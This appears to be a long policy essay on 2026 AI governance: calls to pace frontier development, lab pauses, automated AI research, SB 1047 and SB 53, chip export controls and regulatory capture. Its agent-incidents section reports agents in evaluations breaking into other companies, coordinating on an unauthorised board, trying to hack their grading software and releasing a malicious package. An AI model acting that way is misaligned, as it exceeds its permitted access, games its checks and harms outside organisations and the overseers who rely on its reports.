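In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which persuaded him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

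Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei admitted that the second step raises legal difficulties. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so they would need the government's help.

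Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Ball takes a similar view of regulation. Both think people should act once they understand the problem well enough to use the time or power they gain.

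Delay can also do harm. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a one-year delay would mean that some people die before a cure arrives. But Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building stronger models without switching off the existing ones. Today's models could still transform medicine and science, he argues, so a slowdown would delay only the benefits that need a better model.

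Amodei first wrote that companies should set standards together without waiting for Congress, because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and govern the overall pace of frontier development. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

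Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say more clearly whether he would support a pause that every country joined. If Amodei would, his objection to pausing is about rivals. If he would not, he has to show that companies can build superintelligence safely, and Mowshowitz did not think he had. Mowshowitz also reported that evaluators were getting less than the employee-like access Anthropic and OpenAI had promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

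### The pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work more than once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause model training. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and according to its "Path to Astra" it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again later that month, after disclosing that its agents had probed government websites. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of what Mowshowitz's *AI #188* calls alignment failures.

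Anthropic's pauses were narrower. The company said in an August post, "Improving our alignment and security efforts", that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

These decisions count against the simplest version of the race argument, that no company will ever stop alone. OpenAI gave up time and revenue while its competitors kept working. But the pauses were short, they followed embarrassing incidents, and the company chose when they ended. People can therefore cite these decisions as a reason to trust the companies, because they stopped, or to distrust them, because Astra came out so soon.

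### The replies

Trump refused to slow AI development. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." Yet the voluntary accord he signed in September adopted part of Amodei's plan. According to Mowshowitz, it called on AI companies to bring in embedded evaluators and allowed them to meet and agree on safety standards.

Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about either of Amodei's concerns, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test rather than in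 a product.

Free-market writers have said less about Amodei's proposal than about bans and licences. Yael Ossowski responded that each company should be held accountable under existing law. A few weeks before the July letter, James Pethokoukis attacked Kokotajlo's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. In Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, he likened it to the call for a pause in early 2023. Pethokoukis accepts that superintelligence could come soon. He objected mainly to the economics of the scenario, in which output grows by 50 percent in 2032 and then doubles every year on average until 2037, while employment falls to 12 percent. His objections are good reasons to doubt the forecast, but they do not show that slowing down would be a mistake.

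Ball's position may have moved by October, when he gave a lecture at Harvard as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He said people should stop creating the sorts of AI that could end human primacy, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. He preferred agreements between companies and the government, backed by incentives, to direct regulation. He feared regulation would drive such work underground, as the war on drugs had done. The Harvard Salient is a student publication and its account is hostile, so its paraphrases need some caution. If they are accurate, Ball now wants to steer what companies build but still resists direct regulation.

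His theory of reactive government is also a problem for anyone who opposes a slowdown. If officials should respond when the public wants something, they already seem to have reason to act, since two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to Rodriguez. A poll doesn't show which policy would help, but it makes it harder to argue on democratic grounds that government action is premature.

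### How close AI research is to automating itself

Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* observes that the main dispute about pacing is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. Ball told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he did not think fully automated researchers were especially close. He expected that people would keep supplying the big ideas and that scarce computing power would slow development.

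His tone had changed five months later, when Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* began with the claim that American laboratories had started to automate large fractions of their research and engineering. He expected their effective workforces to grow within a year or two from thousands to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI agents. But he still thought models were unreliable in experiments lasting several days and often failed completely at finding interesting hypotheses.

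Ball used a rough example to show how widely outcomes could vary. Amodei estimates that human researchers make each laboratory's use of computing power about four times as efficient every year. If automated researchers increased that gain by only 20 percent, it would be 4.8-fold a year. If they doubled it, it would be eightfold, and in the extreme case, where ten times as many researchers found ten times as much, it would be 40-fold. Over two years, the gains would compound to about 23, 64 and 1,600 times, compared with 16 times at the human pace. A government might manage a 23-fold gain with its present tools, but could hardly manage a 1,600-fold one.

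Some safety advocates had timelines not much shorter than his. A member of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project commented under Part II that current systems were speeding up AI research by less than 50 percent overall, and that full automation was probably still some years away, though it could conceivably come that year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more confident by May. He wrote in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) that he now believed "we are living in the time" when AI research would be automated from end to end.

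The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic said in September that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research "intern", but Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours.

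Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes the disagreement among outside analysts. METR studied private data from Anthropic and found that progress had accelerated in late 2025 without faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, which is a smaller share of total progress. If yearly progress rose from 10 points to 15, AI would account for four of the extra five points and other causes for the remaining 11. The finding depends on a measure of ability that Anthropic devised and on figures outsiders cannot check.

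On the other side, the technologist Ramez Naam argued that AI still automates only short pieces of research and that each improvement adds less speed than the last. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found diminishing returns to research spending. They concluded that good ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which is roughly what Ball had told Kokotajlo a year before. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that AI had gone from failing at simple sums to solving a famous mathematical problem in about three years, and he expects similar progress in AI research.

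Ball's literal claim has held up so far, because nobody has shown a fully automated researcher. His expectation that people would still supply the important hypotheses also fits most of the public evidence. The computing bottleneck looks weaker than he suggested, if METR is right that progress sped up while compute grew at its old rate. A forecast that something is not close also becomes less useful each month, and anyone who relied on his forecast in 2025 to put off building an audit system could have spent the past year building it.

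### What the agent incidents say about waiting for harm

Ball and the libertarians both expect to learn from visible harm. The incidents of 2026 are the best test so far of how that works with AI agents.

OpenAI's agents broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, during a cybersecurity evaluation, Axios reported. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board. Amodei wrote that some sacrificed themselves for the group's success and that they tried to hack the software grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

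This can be read as trial and error working well. A minor accident exposed a dangerous pattern, OpenAI stopped to fix it, and other companies had reason to check their own tests. Thousands of lab employees and their managers became more cautious without a catastrophe.

Waiting for visible harm depends on somebody noticing the harm promptly, but here the developers themselves were slow to find out. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, some as early as April. One model had released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

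The next warning might also come too soon before a disaster for legislators to respond. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a worried executive's guess and may well be wrong, but California took almost two years to go from the first text of SB 1047 to having a frontier safety law in force. If a terrible incident does follow a harmless one within six to 12 months, a legislature that starts work after the harmless one will probably finish too late.

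Governments can act faster than that when they skip the legislature. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market in a single evening in June, without a public standard or much explanation. Waiting until the last moment may therefore lead officials to improvise at their own discretion, which Ball and Thierer both dislike, rather than write a better-informed rule. Ball's original argument left out this risk.

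### Whether SB 1047 would have applied

In September 2025 Ball told 80,000 Hours that the veto of SB 1047 had done little harm, because there had been no catastrophe that the bill would have prevented. None of the 2026 incidents was a catastrophe either. But the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that the veto did little harm. If the yearly chance of one were 1 percent, two years would pass without one about 98 percent of the time.

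The attack on Hugging Face is a fairer test of the bill. OpenAI's models were probably large and expensive enough for the bill to cover, and the yearly outside audit might have exposed weak test environments.

The bill's central prohibition would have been harder to apply. It covered the release of a dangerous model and most other uses, but it exempted use solely for training or "reasonable evaluation", and the agents were in an evaluation. A prosecutor could have argued that a test that ends with a break-in at another company is not reasonable. The damage also fell far below the bill's $500 million threshold for critical harm.

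Its reporting duty would have added little in this case. Developers would have had 72 hours after learning of a safety incident to tell the state, and OpenAI told the public a day after it identified its agents. The duty would not have helped during the week before that, when OpenAI did not yet know.

SB 53 was in force at the time and did not stop the attack either. It treats loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

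A rule aimed at this failure would have required developers to contain and monitor their agents during tests. The drafters of SB 1047 focused on what might happen after a model left the laboratory, so Ball can say that an early law would have directed attention to the wrong stage. Wiblin can answer that a state with audits already under way could have added test environments to the auditors' list that autumn, whereas California had to start again because it had dropped its audit requirement to get SB 53 passed.

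## What competition with China requires

Opponents of strict AI rules, or of any slowdown, often argue that China would carry on regardless. This argument combines four claims that people can accept or reject separately:

- China is close behind the United States.
- Regulation would cost the United States its lead.
- Losing the lead would be disastrous.
- The United States and China cannot reach an agreement that either could trust.

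Anyone who opposes a particular law because of the race with China has to show that the law would slow American companies enough for China to catch up, that this would do great harm, and that Washington could not get Beijing to slow down too. A law that delays the companies by a week would not let China catch up, however dangerous China is.

### Who accepts which claim

Adam Thierer accepts most of the argument. He wrote its libertarian version, *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, with Keegan McBride, an Oxford lecturer and non-resident fellow at FAI. McBride and Thierer (2025) say that if the United States accepts new limits on its AI industry, other countries will catch up or even race ahead, with disastrous results for national security. They call the United States the clear leader and do not say that China is close, but they warn that American dominance is not a given.

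Anthropic agrees about the stakes. In a 2025 filing on chip exports, it told the Commerce Department that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". But it also wants mandatory testing of frontier models, so it evidently does not think every rule would forfeit the lead. Some conservatives hold both views too. Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* (2024) took seriously the prospect of AGI within the decade. It called for the United States to keep its lead, but also for oversight of the training of the strongest models and mandatory incident reports.

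MIRI rejects the usual reason for fearing that China will build superintelligence first. If superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, as MIRI argues, it makes no difference which country builds it.

Ball considers a global pause effectively impossible, so he accepts at least part of the claim about agreement. But he also proposes outside audits, which shows he thinks American companies can follow some rules and still stay ahead.

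Some rules would shorten the US lead over China more than others. A disclosure law such as SB 53 would shorten it by almost nothing. If a 30-day government test delayed a release by the full 30 days, it would shorten a four-month lead in released products by about a quarter, though the developer could keep training its next model in the meantime. A halt to training would shorten the lead by a day for each day it lasted.

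Rivalry with China can also serve as a reason for more government control. Stephen Pimentel argued in Blaze Media's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026) that officials were counting on "the specter of Chinese technological rivalry" to make people accept secret reviews of AI models by security agencies.

### How far behind China is

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a rough guide to how far behind China is. In July the UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

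These estimates compare what models can do and leave out how many copies each country can run. A country whose model is only slightly weaker could still run far fewer agents at once if it has far fewer chips. The gap may also become harder to measure. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), China's government proposed export controls on some Chinese AI technology in October, and outsiders will have less to test if Chinese companies publish fewer models.

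American companies lead Chinese ones by four to seven months, so the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research sounds reckless. If they stopped for a year while Chinese companies continued at the same pace, China would end the year five to eight months ahead.

But this comparison assumes that China's pace does not depend on America's. ChinaTalk calls Chinese AI companies "fast followers", and followers can save a lot of work by reading the leader's published research, avoiding approaches that have already failed, and using distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). If the leader stops, the follower soon has less to copy and must make its own discoveries.

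The table shows how much this could matter. It assumes that China is six months behind and uses invented paces for each country, expressed relative to that country's pace today.

| American pace | Chinese pace | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 6 months |
| Stopped | Half | 12 months |
| Half | Full | 12 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 24 months |
| Half | Half | Never |

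Amodei has proposed slower progress rather than a halt, so the cases in which America continues at half pace are closer to his plan. Two years at half pace would give researchers one extra year to work on safety. If Chinese companies slowed to three-quarters of their current pace, China would catch up only at the end of those two years. If both countries slowed by half, America's lead would double from six months to 12, because China would take twice as long to make the same progress.

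Nobody knows how much Chinese companies would slow down without a leader to follow. Automated AI research makes this harder to predict. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as central to the debate over American technology controls. Once self-improvement is under way, a six-month lead could become a very large gap in ability. Giving up the lead would then be a much greater loss, but the process that makes the lead so valuable is also the one Amodei most wants to slow.

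### Why chips divide the camps

Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and more to run many copies of it. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese AI companies call the chip shortage their critical bottleneck, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026).

Many safety advocates and some AGI-aware conservatives support these controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, but reversed the decision in July. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions*, Brad Carson, Tim Fist, Samuel Hammond and others asked the Commerce Secretary to restore the ban.

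Some safety advocates value export controls for a reason unrelated to outcompeting China. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) discusses export policy in connection with a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development. A government that knows where the chips are is more likely to notice a banned training run.

Many libertarians see the controls as trade restrictions. Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* argues that controls on chips and models hold back innovation and hurt American businesses. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), which is not a libertarian group, wants to keep advanced chips out of China's military systems but warned that sweeping restrictions would isolate American firms and create openings for Chinese competitors.

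It is hard to argue both that losing to China would be a disaster and that American companies should sell China the hardware it is short of. Supporters of sales usually reply that they keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology, while a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* sets out both sides, but notes that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign firms as Chinese ones improve. Sales may therefore create less dependence than their supporters hope.

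A narrower dispute concerns supply. In August 2026 Hammond signed a letter saying that legal chip sales to China were worsening shortages in the United States and allied countries. In *Export Controls*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell replies that the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip than the H20, has different manufacturing and packaging constraints from the newer chips meant for American buyers. If he is right, selling H200s to China would not necessarily leave American developers with fewer of the best chips.

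### What Ball and Hammond want

Hammond's August letter, published in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), urged House leaders to add three export control bills to the annual defence bill. His co-signers came from two conservative groups, American Compass and Heritage Action. The bills would tighten the limits on chip sales, require technology that verifies where advanced chips are, and press allies to match American controls on chipmaking tools.

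Ball has been more ambivalent. In January 2025 he wrote in *Diffusion Confusion*, on Hyperdimensional, that the 2022 controls were either the wisest or the most disastrous decision of Joe Biden's presidency. He compared them to Britain's attempt to keep its textile machinery secret, which failed after Francis Cabot Lowell memorised the designs in British factories and took them back to Massachusetts. But he doubted that the United States had a choice. American AI companies were already short of chips, and he did not think politicians would let Nvidia sell a million of them to China for long.

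He was responding to the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which divided the world into three groups. Close allies such as Japan could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and Iran could buy none of the controlled ones. In most other countries, a company could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100s a year without a licence. Larger orders needed one and counted towards a national cap. The rule also required licences to put the most advanced closed models in foreign data centres.

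Ball's main criticism was that "rules beget rules". The 2022 controls limited how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. Officials closed that gap in 2023, but Chinese companies could still order chips through other countries or rent computing power there. The diffusion rule added another 168 pages to address this. By Ball's count, the controls had grown by most of a thousand pages in three years without a vote in Congress. He also thought the rule relied on guesses about the technology, including that developers would always need large clusters of scarce chips. He conceded that it fixed real gaps and that he had no better idea.

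The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. But the gaps remained, and on 16 November 2026 the department issued a 132-page rule that requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and limits how much computing power overseas data centres can rent to Chinese firms. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* points out that the limit does not cover data centres in the United States, so Chinese companies might rent computers in Virginia instead. Ball was right that one rule leads to another, but the process continued after the administration dropped the diffusion rule.

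Ball is less ambivalent about chipmaking machines. In *Export Control Loopholes*, Ball (2025) told a House subcommittee that China makes all its advanced AI chips with older lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, some of which it can still buy legally. American toolmakers also lose sales to foreign rivals such as Tokyo Electron, whose governments let them sell equivalent equipment. He called this "the worst of both worlds", because American firms bear the cost and China gets the tools anyway.

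Ball wanted the government to try diplomacy first. If that failed, the United States could use its power to control foreign goods that contain American technology or are made with it. He has since joined OpenAI, which competes for the same chips.

### H200 sales and the November push in Congress

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule in effect imposed a 25 percent fee and capped China's purchases of each chip at half of that chip's American sales. CNAS calculated that China could get almost 900,000 H200s or equivalent chips. The Council on Foreign Relations called the policy strategically incoherent because applying its security conditions faithfully would probably block most sales, while enforcing them loosely would address none of the dangers.

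Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but that none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The episode therefore offers almost no evidence about whether selling chips helps China catch up or keeps it dependent.

Rented computing power has mattered more. ChinaTalk estimates that it supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing. The White House stated that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand. Ryan Fedasiuk of FAI, who supports the November rule, later said the same in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. Hammond's letter cites reports that some of the training took place in China. Either way, Moonshot used American hardware that it could not legally have bought for use in China.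 China's short lag is therefore poor evidence that it could keep up without American chips.

*The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, defends the old arrangement as a deliberate trade-off, arguing that offshore data centres drew Chinese developers away from Chinese chips and gave the United States a chance to monitor their work. But the column also mentions a Reuters report that stronger controls on chips and distillation were slowing China within weeks. If that effect lasts, it would support the advocates of controls, though a few weeks is a short time to judge by.

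Congress has found it easier to agree on restricting China than on regulating American developers. In November members of both parties pushed to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill, with support from the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries. Spying allegations involving Nvidia, which China's foreign ministry called a smear, helped their effort. Lau and colleagues report that the revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, as well as remote access to them.

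### Whether Beijing would keep an agreement

McBride and Thierer favour talking to China but think it would be "foolish" for the United States to accept binding limits. They argue that countries with different values will not agree on what makes AI safe, and that nobody could check compliance without deep access to models and data that companies and governments want to keep secret. They also expect states to cheat when their security is at stake. As evidence of China's attitude, they cite its refusal to sign even a non-binding document on military AI.

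The point about values has less force against a treaty like MIRI's, which would limit the amount of computing used in training, because the parties would have to agree on a number rather than on values. Verification is a harder problem. McBride and Thierer say that inspectors can monitor nuclear weapons because some components are scarce and hard to move, whereas training advanced AI is getting cheaper. But the most advanced chips are scarce too, and Ball's testimony describes how few companies can make the equipment for producing them. Inspectors might be able to count large clusters of chips for some years, but their job would be much harder once a small cluster was enough to train advanced AI.

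The United States and China have recently reached agreements on easier subjects. At their September meeting in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for urgent warnings about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

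The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that AI makes. That goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither country can check whether the other is complying.

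These agreements show that Beijing will discuss AI risks even during a dispute over chips, but not that it would accept limits on training. Xi called in Shenzhen for the two countries to coordinate so that AI stays under human control, but a country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking the one ahead to be careful. Trump publicly ruled out stronger measures. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that he told the summit the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. Since Washington has not offered binding limits, nobody knows whether Beijing would refuse them.

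### Evidence that would change the argument

The race argument would be weaker if Chinese progress slowed whenever American companies held back their best models. OpenAI's decision to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra could be a small test of this, because Chinese developers cannot distil a model without access to it. The argument would also be weaker if mandatory audits delayed American companies by days rather than months, or if Beijing let foreign inspectors count the chips in a Chinese data centre.

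The argument would be stronger if a Chinese company reached an important new ability first, especially with Chinese chips, because neither copying nor gaps in export controls could easily explain that. China's use of the new incident channel will also be informative. If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory broke into foreign computers and Beijing kept the break-in secret, Americans would have good reason to doubt that Beijing would report a banned training run.

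## Whether early rules protect the largest firms

Companies sometimes gain from rules that bind them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own advantage, a pattern political scientists call regulatory capture. The people who campaign for a rule can still be sincere. Bruce Yandle, also an economist, observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. Many libertarians see AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the frontier developers as the bootleggers.

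An AI law could entrench the leading companies by imposing costs that small firms can't afford, by requiring a licence that only established firms can get, or by making it too risky to release open-weight models.

### Compliance costs

If a law made every AI developer spend $5 million a year on audits and paperwork, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, but 25 percent for one that takes in $20 million. Legislators can avoid this disparity by exempting small firms. The table compares a law that covers every developer with one that applies only above $500 million in revenue, the threshold SB 53 uses for its heavier duties.

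| Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25 percent | Nothing |
| $100 million | 5 percent | Nothing |
| $499 million | 1 percent | Nothing |
| $501 million | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| $50 billion | 0.01 percent | 0.01 percent |

The exemption might discourage slow-growing companies from crossing the $500 million revenue threshold. A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million owes $5 million. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it has to reach about $525 million before the extra profit covers that amount. Some French companies seem to stay small for a similar reason. In a 2016 study, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found an unusual number with just under 50 employees, the size at which many French labour laws start to apply. But the threshold probably matters little to a successful AI start-up,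 because a company that doubles its revenue every year would get from $500 million to $525 million in under four weeks.

Compute thresholds are easier to avoid because a developer chooses the size of a training run. A company planning to use 1.1 × 10^26 operations could cut the run by a tenth to stay under 10^26, and its model would be only slightly weaker. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may have an incentive to do this. A compute threshold also doesn't reliably exempt small firms, since a start-up with rich investors can cross it before it has any revenue.

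Revenue can understate what such a start-up can afford, and its spending on AI is a better guide. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit applies to companies with more than $50 million in revenue that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For a company just above both thresholds, a $5 million audit would cost 10 percent of its revenue but only 1.5 percent of what it spends on AI each year.

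Exemptions don't help a newcomer once it qualifies as large. In the table, the company that has just passed the threshold pays about 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the one that earns $50 billion. Legislators can reduce that gap by adding duties in stages, as the FRONTIER Act does.

### Licences and liability

A licence can keep out even a well-funded company. Someone has to decide what counts as a safe way to build a model, and most people who know enough to do that work for the leading developers. If the standard describes what those developers already do, a rival with a different method has to persuade the regulator that its method is safe too. Ball's audit plan has a milder version of this problem, because its auditors would start from the leading companies' own frameworks.

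In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues looked at licensing in other industries. One study they cite found that new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established manufacturers. Another linked lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state would license health care occupations. They also cite a median cost of $985 million to bring a new drug to market, but that figure covers all research and development, much of which a company would do even if it needed no approval. Licensing can also improve the quality of service, as studies of previously unregulated health care occupations found.

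Guha and colleagues also show that a licence requirement that covers only big companies could miss a start-up just as it releases something important. A bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, for example, would have applied to companies with many users, but OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. Legislators who want to protect small firms therefore have to accept some risk that one of those firms will build a dangerous model.

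Liability affects open-weight models most. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, close accounts and charge customers enough to cover the risk of a lawsuit. It can't do any of this for copies that strangers run on their own computers, and it may earn nothing from those copies. If courts hold the developer responsible for them, it takes on a large legal risk by releasing the weights and earns little revenue in return.

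SB 1047 raised the fear that liability would deter companies from releasing open models, because its duty of care extended to copies that other people had modified, unless they had spent more than $10 million on retraining. The deterrent would be strongest for rich companies, because Meta can pay a $1 billion judgment and a start-up with $20 million can't. Rich companies are also the ones that can afford to train a strong model and give it away, so the liability could remove some of the best open models without stopping reckless small developers.

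### What the companies have asked for

On 14 September 2026, the Monday after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, Vice President JD Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them". He said it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*. Vance didn't name a company or explain what it might gain. The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* inferred that he was worried about large firms winning terms that favoured them over their competitors.

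David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pigman, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, February 2026).

The companies' record is less consistent than either man suggested. Sam Altman recommended a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023. But the next year, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic objected to an early version, obtained amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Axios (2025) found that by March 2025 the top companies had stopped asking for regulation and were promoting policies to help them grow and beat China. In June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium on state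 laws. In July, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Meta refused.

OpenAI changed its position in 2026. On 9 September its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* noted that the endorsement came late for two of the bills, which Governor Newsom signed the same day. The following week Lehane backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the company's first support for a federal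 audit mandate.

Much of the industry's political money has gone towards lighter rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders had given $50 million to Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gave to the group, which OpenAI called a personal donation. He later dropped a planned second gift and explained to staff that the matter had become "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

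Meta set aside $65 million for two groups that work on state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, gives to both parties through an ordinary corporate fund. Anthropic has given to a group on the other side, Public First Action, which opposes federal preemption, according to Reuters.

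Most of the big AI companies opposed SB 1047. This fits poorly with a simple theory of regulatory capture, in which they would have supported strict rules to shut out competitors. Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. It backs many start-ups, so its opposition fits the theory that rules hurt small firms, but it has also invested in OpenAI, so it has an interest in a large firm's success.

A more plausible worry is that companies will support rules that require what they already do. SB 53 is partly such a rule, because it requires little new work from a developer that already publishes a safety framework and more from one that has to write its first. Anthropic, which has built its reputation on safety, stands to gain more from this than most companies. But SB 53 puts the same duties on Anthropic's largest competitors and exempts small ones from the heaviest, so it would be a poor way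 to shut out start-ups.

OpenAI's September proposal could affect small firms more than it first appears. According to NDTV, the company wants rules that depend on what a model can do rather than on the size of its developer. It also wants them to cover only the few companies with the most powerful models and not to restrict open models. These aims will be hard to reconcile for long. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by only about four months, so an ability that only three companies have today may soon be available in a free download. Congress would then have to raise the capability threshold, explicitly exempt small or open developers, or extend the rules to them. Whether the bill protects the largest firms depends partly on which of these it provides for.

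### Whether open-weight models disperse power

Ball began defending open-source models partly because he feared concentrated power. He argued that if many organisations can make capable AI systems, a few companies will have less power over everyone else, and he thought regulation could do real harm to open models. He told 80,000 Hours that in public he talked more about innovation and the spread of technology, because those arguments made more sense to people at the time.

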